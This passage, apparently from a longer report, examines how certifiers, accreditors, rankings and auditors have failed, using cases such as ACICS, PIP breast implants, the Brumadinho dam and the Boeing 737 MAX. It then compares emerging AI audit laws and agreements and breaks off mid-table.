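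ITT Technical Institute, a chain that ACICS accredited, closed in September 2016. In 2022, after a review of internal records and testimony from managers and recruiters, the U.S. Department of Education announced that the government would cancel former students' remaining federal loans (*Education Department approves $3.9 billion group discharge for 208,000 borrowers*, 2022).

A much smaller college shows in more detail how ACICS worked. Reagan National University, in South Dakota, had about 50 students when it applied in 2016. In the decision that ended ACICS's recognition, the U.S. Department of Education (2021) recounts what happened:

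- In February 2017, five evaluators spent two days at the college and found 16 violations of ACICS's standards. ACICS put off its decision twice while the college sent more evidence.
- In December 2017, it accredited the college for two years, although some of the violations remained.
- In October 2019, another five-person team saw classes in session and spoke to staff and students. It found 28 violations, at a college that by then had about 70 students.
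- In early 2020, a USA Today reporter visited twice and found the college closed. ACICS sent someone unannounced, who reported that the campus appeared abandoned. The college gave up its university accreditation that day.

The evaluators noticed that something was wrong. ACICS made its worst mistake afterwards, when it approved a college that it knew did not meet its standards. Better-trained visitors would not have prevented this. The case also suggests that a scheduled visit may reveal little about the rest of the year, since a reporter who arrived unannounced learned something that two teams of evaluators had not.

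ACICS replied that many agencies let new applicants show progress towards full compliance, and that its shorter two-year approval allowed closer supervision. It added that the college had never taken part in federal student aid, and that no rule required an agency to check between regular reviews whether a college had closed. It also objected that the reporter had no apparent expertise in federal recognition criteria, but he didn't need that expertise to find that the building was locked.

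The department found ACICS similarly passive in other cases. A state audit of a college in Virginia found academic problems that the department thought ACICS should have found on its own visit. ACICS then waited for the state's final report instead of acting itself. When members of the public commented on another applicant, ACICS forwarded the comments to the applicant for a reply, but later could not produce evidence that it had analysed either. ACICS pointed out that it had never accredited this applicant.

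The U.S. Department of Education took six years to remove the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS). It withdrew recognition in December 2016, but a federal judge ruled that officials had ignored relevant evidence, and a new education secretary, Betsy DeVos, restored recognition in 2018. The department ended it permanently in August 2022 and gave the remaining colleges 18 months to find another agency. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied with any reasonable reading of the rules, but it decided to dissolve, by which time it had 44 institutions left.

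Scholl doubted that governments would shut down a lenient verifier, but American officials withdrew this agency's recognition twice. Still, colleges had plenty of warning to leave the agency, and the threat of withdrawal may not much deter an agency that expects to contest it for six years.

### Letting colleges switch agencies

President Trump's administration thinks the existing agencies face too little competition. In April 2025 he ordered changes to the system, and the department published its final rule in October 2026. Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a new agency will no longer need two years of experience before it applies for federal recognition. Colleges don't have to wait for the department's permission to switch agencies, and the department will accept their reasons unless they are trying to evade oversight or get federal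 aid dishonestly. The rule takes effect in July 2027.

Nicholas Kent, the official in charge, said that the agencies had behaved like a cartel, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*. Duane Morris' *Coalition of 23 State Attorneys General Opposes Proposed Federal Higher Education Accreditation* (2026) reports that the attorneys general warned of the opposite problem, a "race to the bottom" that would leave states less able to rely on the agencies' verdicts.

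Chile's vehicle inspections support the attorneys general, since stations there passed more cars when a competitor arrived. Colleges switch agencies less readily than drivers switch inspection stations, but they have far more money at stake. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that public university systems in Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and other states plan to move to a new agency backed by Florida governor Ron DeSantis. The new agency might be stricter or more efficient than the old ones, but it will still need members, and colleges that have just shown they are willing to leave an agency are in a good position to bargain.

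The rule also requires agencies to examine results more closely by reviewing outcomes for individual programmes, including completion, employment, graduates' earnings and, where relevant, licensing exam scores. But each agency sets its own pass mark, so one that wants more members could review all these outcomes and still set the mark very low.

The department has meanwhile become stricter with some existing agencies. In October 2026, it found that three large agencies that accredit career colleges had failed to meet 21, 17 and 10 of its criteria. It barred the first two from accrediting new institutions for a year (Duane Morris, *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies*, 2026). These findings concern how the agencies work, so they don't measure how well the colleges teach.

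A government that can close an agency may also use that power for purposes other than protecting quality. Trump had called university accreditation a "secret weapon" for taking back institutions from the "radical left", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Secret Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July*. The new rule makes agencies consider colleges' policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity. The department says the rule doesn't require any particular policy or allow the department to police speech. An official at the Council for Higher Education Accreditation, which represents the field, said some agencies were "guessing in the dark" about what the department expects. An agency that has to guess might judge colleges by what it thinks will please the government, even if no college can influence the agency.

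Independently of the accrediting agencies, the U.S. Department of Education will compare the earnings of a programme's graduates with those of people who have only the next lower qualification. Graduates of undergraduate programmes must earn more than the typical high school graduate. A programme that fails the test in two years out of three loses access to federal direct loans, with delays and exemptions for some programmes.

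Colleges would find it hard to falsify their graduates' earnings, and a lenient agency can't lower the pass mark. But earnings depend on the subject and who enrols as well as the teaching, so a mediocre nursing course could pass easily while an excellent theatre course failed. If a college closed the theatre course, its average graduate earnings would rise without any improvement in teaching.

### How Britain grades research

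British academics have assessed one another's research for public funding since 1986, first in the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) and later in the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Panels in each subject read a selection of publications from every university and rate their originality, significance and rigour, with four stars for the best work.

In REF 2021, the latest completed exercise, publications counted for 60% of the result, effects outside academia for 25% and the research environment for 15%. Universities had to include all staff with significant responsibility for research, and submitted an average of 2.5 publications for each full-time post. The next exercise is due in 2029.

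The results guide about £2 billion a year of public funding. In England, four-star work earns four times as much as the same amount of three-star work, and lower grades earn nothing. If 40% of a department's work has four stars and 45% has three, its weighted score is 4 × 40 + 45 = 205. Moving 10% of the work from three stars to four raises the score to 235, an increase of about 15%. A university therefore has a strong reason to concentrate on papers close to that boundary, and much less reason to reward textbooks or good teaching.

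Universities can also improve their results by choosing what to submit. In REF 2014, they could leave out researchers. Omitting someone with only two-star papers raised a department's average grade without reducing its research funding, although its research was the same. The 2021 rules made this harder, but a university could still exclude someone by moving them to a teaching-only contract.

The share of work rated four stars rose from 30% in 2014 to 41% in 2021. Some of this may be real improvement, but the rules had also changed. Researchers normally submitted four publications each in 2014, but could submit fewer in 2021. If a researcher's four papers deserve 4, 3, 3 and 2 stars, submitting only the best two raises her average from 3 to 3.5, although her papers are no better.

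Cit counts can be used to check the panels' grades. *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review led by James Wilsdon, compared the panels' grades for individual papers with citation counts and other measures, and found too little agreement for the measures to replace the panels. In 2019 Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman replied that, because the REF allocates money to universities, grades and citations should be compared using each university's overall results. At that level, they found fairly good agreement in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

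Both findings can be true because averaging removes a lot of noise. Suppose a tenth of the variation in panel grades comes from real differences between departments, and the same is true of citations. The remaining variation in each is unrelated to the other. For single papers, the correlation between grades and citations is only 0.1. For averages of 100 papers per department, it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 0.92

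This works only if the errors are independent. If panels and citations both favour fashionable topics, averaging will not remove that bias, and the two will agree more closely than they should. Some panels also receive citation data, and their members may recognise a prestigious journal. Agreement is encouraging, but citations are not a fully independent check on the grades. It would also help to give the same papers to two separate panels and see how often they disagreed.

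### Paying for publications and rewarding citations

In the 1990s, Australia began basing part of universities' funding on a simple count of their publications. In 2003 Linda Butler reported that Australia's share of the world's journal articles had grown, with the largest increases in less-cited journals. Her study became a standard example of people producing more of whatever a formula counts.

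Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström disputed this in 2017. Using longer data series, they found that Australian research had increased in both quantity and citation impact after the change. They also had trouble reproducing the decline when they reconstructed Butler's data. They concluded that any effect the formula had on quality was positive.

Their results seriously weaken the claim that Australia proves counting publications ruins research. They are weaker evidence that the formula improved research, because other policies were changing too and nobody knows how Australian researchers would have fared without the formula. The increase Butler found in papers in less-cited journals could also have happened while other work improved. A professor might write her best paper as carefully as before and then send two minor ones to less demanding journals.

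Citations were a reasonable outside check in Australia because the formula counted publications rather than citations. In Italy, a 2010 reform made citations themselves more valuable. Candidates for promotion in many fields then had to reach thresholds based partly on citations, including citations from their own papers.

In 2019 Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich measured the share of citations to each country's papers that came from papers with an author from the same country. Italy's share rose sharply after the reform compared with other G10 countries, across most fields. They considered other explanations, such as changes in international collaboration, and concluded that Italian researchers were citing themselves and one another strategically.

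National totals don't show which citations were strategic, and some were presumably deserved. But the timing and the comparison with other countries make the explanation quite persuasive. It also means Italy's total citations became a poorer guide to whether its research had improved. Citations from abroad would be a better guide, as long as promotion committees didn't start rewarding those too.

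### Law schools and their ranking

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* did not need approval from any agency or panel to begin ranking law schools. Deans cared about its rankings because applicants read them. In 2007 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described what deans, professors and other law school staff had told them about the rankings' effects.

Much of the change was in where schools spent money and attention. They gave more scholarships to applicants with high test scores because the ranking used those scores, which left less money for applicants who needed financial help. They sent brochures to academics elsewhere who might fill in the magazine's reputation survey. Careers staff spent time finding out whether graduates had jobs when they could have been helping students find them.

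Other changes affected little except the figures. The ranking once counted the test scores of full-time students only, so some schools steered applicants with lower scores into part-time courses. A high median score was then weaker evidence of how able a school's students were, much as Goodhart's claim about statistical patterns would predict. Some schools also reported false figures. In 2011 the law schools at Villanova and the University of Illinois acknowledged that they had published false admissions data.

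Espeland and Sauder found that rankings could create the differences they were supposed to measure. Suppose two schools are equally good, but chance puts one ten places higher. Better-qualified applicants choose it, and academics who know little about either school rate it more highly in the next survey. After a few years it may have stronger students, although its teaching has not changed.

Their interviews are good evidence of how schools responded, but can't establish how much students lost or gained. Some responses may have helped students. A school worried about its employment figures might hire more careers advisers, and one worried about the bar exam, which graduates must usually pass to practise law, might give weaker students extra teaching. After several leading schools withdrew from the ranking in 2022, the magazine gave much more weight to jobs and bar exam results.

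That brought it closer to outcomes that students care about. Outside examiners mark the bar exam, so a law school can't award itself a higher pass rate. It can still raise the rate by admitting only people who were likely to pass anyway. To estimate what the school contributed, a researcher would have to compare graduates who had similar test scores when they arrived.

### Checking Columbia's figures

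Columbia University tied for second place in the U.S. News & World Report ranking of national universities published in 2021. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked some of the data behind the ranking. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated in 2022, using the university's public class directory, that the true share was between 63% and 67%. Columbia had also claimed that every full-time faculty member had the highest degree in their field, but Thaddeus named professors who did not.

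Columbia reviewed its figures and admitted that some were outdated or wrong. Its new estimate of the share of classes that were small was about 57%, even lower than Thaddeus's. It had submitted no data for the next ranking, so the magazine used other sources and placed it 18th. Columbia's teaching can't have worsened that much in a year.

The errors may not have been deliberate, since a large university has to make many decisions about what counts as a class or a full-time professor. But most of the errors Thaddeus found made Columbia look better, and the magazine had printed the figures without catching them. His work was in effect a back-check, which was possible because anyone could look up the classes. Outsiders have far more difficulty checking how a university divides its spending between teaching and everything else.

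Even correct figures would only have shown applicants how large the classes were. Law graduates take a bar exam that their schools don't mark, but Columbia's undergraduates take no common exam with students at other universities, so there is no comparable way to find out how much they learned.

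## Why some certified factories, dams and products failed

When an auditor wrongly certifies a dam as safe, people may not find out until it collapses. Courts and inquiries then collect emails, purchase records and testimony that researchers who compare certified and uncertified firms rarely see. This evidence can show what the auditor examined and sometimes why the auditor missed the danger.

### Breast implants with the wrong gel

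More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received silicone implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. To sell them in the European Union, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a certifier that a government has designated to assess medical devices. PIP chose and paid its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

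TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved the design, which specified a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. It did not test finished implants. It has always maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015).

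*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, describes how PIP used an unapproved gel from October 2002. Employees hid the gel when they knew an audit was coming, and PIP deleted its purchases of that gel from the computer records. But it did not invent purchases of the approved gel. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, yet made about 20,000 implants. Auditors visited that November and checked the purchasing department.

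TÜV Rheinland argued that the mismatch was much harder to spot than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, work out how much of it the implants needed, and allow for stocks left over from earlier years. It also said that about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a normal rate for the industry. If that figure is right, even tracking outcomes instead of paperwork would have given no warning for years.

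Health inspectors discovered the wrong gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. French courts took more than a decade to decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held in 2013 that it was, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld a finding that the missing purchases were an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

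The court sent the question of damages back to an appeal court in Lyon, because the previous judges had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants sold before the fraud began. In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each. The women's lawyer expects further decisions over the next two years, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

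TÜV Rheinland's statement on the 2023 rulings, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), stresses that criminal courts recognised the firm as a victim of PIP's fraud. That is consistent with the civil rulings, since the firm's auditors could have been both deceived and careless.

### A factory fire three weeks after certification

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes workplace safety. Factories normally choose and pay their SA8000 certifier. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) described the certificate as the result of an audit of policies, procedures and documentation.

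RINA (2018) says that it audited the factory in two stages and found that it complied. It accepts that the factory probably no longer complied at the time of the fire, but says its assessment was two months earlier. By this account, RINA issued the certificate based on information that was about five weeks old.

Whether conditions could have changed that quickly depends on the hazard. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. A manager can unlock a door for an auditor and lock it again the same afternoon, but window bars are harder to remove and put back. If the bars were there during the audit, RINA's explanation covers only part of what went wrong. In 2020, a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but that doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out.

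Survivors and labour groups complained to the Italy National Contact Point (2020), a government office that mediates disputes over international guidelines for companies but cannot punish them. The office recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without accepting liability, and that it adapt its checks to the risks of countries and industries like Pakistan's textile sector. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that RINA had refused to sign a mediated agreement that would have paid the families. RINA also refused to let the office publish the conciliator's report, so much less is publicly known about what its auditors did than in the PIP case.

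### A dam declared stable

The mining company Vale stored waste from an iron mine behind a dam near Brumadinho, Brazil. It hired outside engineers to assess the dam. In September 2018 a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German firm separate from TÜV Rheinland, declared the dam stable. It collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people.

The Brumadinho certificate covered the stability of the dam itself, not a management system. Engineers measure a dam's stability by its factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail, so engineers require a margin above that. TÜV SÜD's employees noticed that the dam fell short of the required margin, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. They allegedly switched to a faulty calculation method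 that let the dam pass, instead of refusing to declare it stable.

If a dam needs a safety factor of 1.3 and the first calculation gives 1.1, engineers may have good reason to change the method, because the first one may have been too cautious. But if they look for a new method only when the result is too low, their errors will all favour the client, much like the adjustments that enlarged the AAA tranches of CDOs.

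Vale may have deceived its auditors as well as pressured them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) accused the company of manipulating dam safety audits from 2016 onwards. It alleged that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, concealed important information from its auditors and removed auditors who stood in the way of a stability declaration. If the last allegation is true, any engineer who considered refusing could see that they would probably be removed too. Vale resolved the case in 2023 for $55.9 million. The case was about whether Vale had misled investors, so it did not settle whether TÜV SÜD was at fault.

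No court has yet decided that question. TÜV SÜD's lawyers told a Munich court that the dam's operator is responsible for its stability, Engineering News reported in *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*. More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million there. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the judges said they would hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees, according to the claimants' law firm, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026).

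The claimants argue that a refusal to issue the certificate would have led to evacuations, public warnings and limits on the mine. A court may therefore have to judge whether Vale would have evacuated people or looked for a more compliant engineer.

Criminal proceedings are also unfinished. ECCHR, a human rights group that supports victims, reports in *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) that the trial opened in February 2026. The hearings are due to run into 2027. Munich prosecutors expect to finish their own investigation by early 2027, eight years after the collapse.

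### An aircraft checked by its maker's employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft designs meet its safety rules, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives did certification work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, which made them much closer to a first party than a third party. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that this arrangement gave them inherent conflicts of interest.

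Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots.

Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. Congressional investigators concluded that this helped the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training, according to Good Morning America. How closely the FAA examined MCAS therefore depended on how Boeing described it.

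Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 an authorized representative at Boeing raised concerns inside the company, including that MCAS might activate repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, written by the Democratic majority's staff and summarised in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA's head had told Congress that the certification system needed improvement but was not broken.

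The FAA grounded the 737 Max and made Boeing change the MCAS software to use two sensors instead of one, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) describes. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors tried only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing at the government's request.

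### Different causes need different remedies

These failures had several causes, and a reform that deals with one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Where it seems to apply | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The audit did not cover the hazard | PIP's finished implants; MCAS, in part | A wider standard; tests of the product |
| The auditee deceived the examiner | PIP; Boeing; Vale, according to the SEC | Unannounced visits; questions to suppliers; protected ways for staff to report concerns |
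| The auditor overlooked evidence it had | PIP's purchases in 2004 | Back-checks; liability |
| The auditor knew and gave way | Brumadinho, as alleged | Assigned auditors; pooled payment; publication of failed calculations |
| Conditions changed after the visit | Ali Enterprises, according to RINA | More frequent unannounced visits; complaints from workers |

Assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat did, would probably not have exposed PIP, because nothing suggests that TÜV Rheinland knew about the gel and kept quiet. An auditor with no interest in pleasing PIP would have read the same documents after the same advance warning. A back-check could have worked if someone had bought a few implants from clinics and sent the gel to a laboratory, as some product certifiers do with goods from shops.

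At Brumadinho, a surprise visit would have added little if the engineers already had a failing result. They needed to be able to refuse to certify the dam without losing the client. Requiring auditors to send the regulator every calculation, including those they later replaced, would also have made it harder to change the method quietly.

More visits help most with hazards that come and go. Suppose a factory locks a fire exit on 30% of working days, but never on the day of an announced audit. One unannounced visit has a 30% chance of finding it locked, and four visits have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance. Workers see the door every day, so a complaints line they trust might do better than any number of visits.

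The problem at Boeing was harder to fix. Moving the authorized representatives onto the FAA's payroll would have removed one conflict of interest, but they would still have needed Boeing's engineers to tell them what MCAS could do. The FAA could have decided itself which systems were safety-critical, but only if it had enough staff who understood them. Outside assessors of AI companies similarly depend on those companies for information.

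### What people took the certificates to mean

After these disasters, the certification firms defended themselves by saying they had promised much less than people had assumed. Clean Clothes Campaign describes SA8000 as a certificate that is supposed to guarantee safety, while RINA describes it as a voluntary standard that encourages organisations to develop a management system. Women with PIP implants could reasonably have thought the European safety mark meant somebody independent had examined the product, but TÜV Rheinland had undertaken to check procedures and a design file.

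Power noticed this gap in financial auditing and thought it suited auditors. It suits certifiers too, because they can use the broad reading to help sell a certificate and the narrow one to help defend it in court. If a clothing brand read SA8000 as narrowly as RINA does, it would have less reason to prefer a certified factory, and the factory would have less reason to pay RINA.

EU law accepts much of the narrow reading. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But when evidence suggests that a device may not comply, they must take all the steps needed to meet their obligations. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), French judges applied this to PIP and found that TÜV Rheinland's French subcontractor should have investigated further, because it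 said it had checked the raw material records.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional inquiry into Boeing, complained that the 737 MAX had been compliant but not safe. Passengers rarely distinguish between the two and have little reason to, since they can't read the rules or inspect the software. Printing an audit's scope on the certificate might help a professional buyer, but most people at risk never see the certificate.

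Brumadinho doesn't fit this pattern. People who lived below the dam correctly understood the declaration to mean that the dam was stable. TÜV SÜD's defence is about who is responsible if the dam was unstable.

### Making auditors pay afterwards

Courts may give auditors a reason to be careful by making them compensate victims. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, another law firm commentary, from CMS, warns notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud may not protect them from liability if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more French rulings from 2024 that support the same conclusion.

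The French approach may encourage auditors to check less if courts punish them only for missing problems in the records they examine. The judges found TÜV Rheinland at fault partly because its auditors had checked the purchasing department and missed the anomaly. Auditors who never asked for that department's records would have faced less blame.

Minimum requirements can limit this. EU rules adopted in 2017 require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so under those rules it would have faced at least one such visit.

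Compensation also comes late. TÜV Rheinland's auditors missed the anomaly in 2004, and the 371 women won final damages in 2026. An auditor that values money 10% less for each year of delay, as in the earlier example, would value a payment 22 years away at about a tenth of its amount. Interim payments came sooner, but the 2015 ruling required hundreds of women to repay them.

The sums may also exceed what a certifier can afford. Paying even €6,000 to each of the 400,000 women would cost €2.4 billion. Liability still matters to victims, especially when the manufacturer has gone out of business, as PIP had. But the threat of liability probably does less to keep auditors careful than the size of the claims suggests.

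### What disasters can't show

People know about these certificates because something terrible happened afterwards. They show how certification can fail, but not how often it does.

Suppose a country has 1,000 certified dams, each with a 0.1% chance of collapse in a year, and 1,000 uncertified ones, each with a 0.5% chance. Over ten years, about 10 certified dams and 50 uncertified ones would collapse. Someone could write a whole book about the 10 certified failures, describing forged data and engineers who gave in to pressure, even though certified dams were a fifth as likely to collapse. The account of any one collapse might be the same if the two rates were reversed, so it would be poor evidence of whether certified dams are safer.

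The choice of cases also affects which causes seem common. Lawyers pursue certifiers when there is someone to sue and documents to use as evidence, so deception and ignored warnings are probably easier to find in court records than honest mistakes. Measuring how much certification reduces the risk would require records of the dams that stood as well as those that fell, but nobody holds inquiries into collapses that auditors prevented.

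## What AI audit laws and agreements require

Laws that require audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are too new to have a record. Illinois passed the first in 2026, and its audits don't start until 2028. For now we can compare these laws only by their terms, such as what the auditor measures a developer against, who pays and what happens after a failure. The record of an older New York City law on hiring software is discouraging.

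### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own plan

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rules cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. From January 2028, each must also hire a third party every year to audit whether its framework covers the required subjects and whether the company has followed it.

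The Act lists ten of these subjects, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the developer decides what to promise on each. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 10% on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons, while another sets its limit at 50%. If both release models that score 30%, only the first has broken its framework. The audit therefore gives developers a reason to make weak or vague promises. They can also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

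The auditor can catch policy–practice decoupling, where a developer ignores its own rules, but not means–ends decoupling, where a developer follows rules that don't make anyone safer. The first kind is still worth catching. The law firm Cooley points out that similar laws in California and New York require frameworks but no independent audit of whether developers follow them.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These terms remove the direct reward for a pass, but the auditor still has an incentive to give one because it wants to be hired again next year.

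The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can make them read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets but leave fewer working papers for anyone who later checks the audit. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors access to staff or to the models.

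The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It makes the redactions itself and must explain them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. However, the Act exempts any full reports that officials hold from public records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

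A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company the audit rules cover. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A bad audit doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

The Illinois Act doesn't require anyone to approve the auditors, who need only "demonstrated competence". CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* calls this the question the law leaves unanswered. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the required ones begin. A trial audit could lead developers to fix problems early, but it could also show them which auditors are lenient, since the Act doesn't require them to publish it.

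### California: approved auditors but no compulsory audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

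The other, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor documentation and misleading reports. A designated organisation can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the terms can't depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

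SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an auditor. Under an earlier version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Developers therefore have less to gain from a certificate, whether or not the model deserved to pass.

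California may add requirements. A group of experts appointed by Newsom is due to report in November 2026 on whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit and whether developers should have to let evaluators work inside their companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### A federal bill that also asks whether the plan is good enough

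The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, contains two kinds of audit. The first is similar to Illinois's. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Auditors would get access to documents, staff and systems.

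The second applies to developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. They would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it or negotiate over a finished draft. The verifier would also have to describe any material limits on its access.

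Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is much closer to what the public cares about than whether a company kept its promises, but it is also much harder to judge. Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the annual chance of catastrophe is below 1%. One honest verifier might estimate the chance at 0.01% and another at 2%, and no existing accident record could show which was right. A developer that could choose its verifier would have an incentive to pick the one with the lower estimate.

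The bill would give the government stronger powers than Illinois has. Each day of a violation could bring a separate penalty of up to $1 million. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the developer to stop using the model, even internally. For less urgent problems, the developer would have to explain how it planned to respond, and the verifier would say whether the plan was adequate.

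None of this is law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October 2026 that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had called for a committee vote in September. If Congress passes a similar law, Illinois could let developers comply with it instead of the state's own law, provided the federal audit requirements are at least as strict.

### New York's proposed repairs

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would add an annual audit to New York's existing AI safety law. Like Illinois's law, it would measure developers against their own frameworks, but it would close some of that law's gaps. The verifier would have to point out where a framework was too unclear to check, which would give developers less reason to write vague ones. The verifier would also assess whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched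 the findings.

The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the full report. Until 2029, developers could pick any verifier that had no financial tie to them, and after that only one that the state had approved. The state could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers for a time after leaving.

The Transparency Coalition's late October 2026 account of the states that had enacted audit measures that year includes Virginia, though Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors. The account does not include New York.

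### Voluntary commitments and the European code

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor might be embarrassed but would face no penalty under it.

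The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers sign it to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test any model that could pose large-scale risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a good deal as long as few evaluators are qualified.

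The developer chooses the evaluators and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but has to justify them to the EU's AI Office. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a developer of general-purpose models that breaks the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Standard | Who chooses and pays | Access | What the public sees | After a failure |
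|---|---|---|---|---|---|
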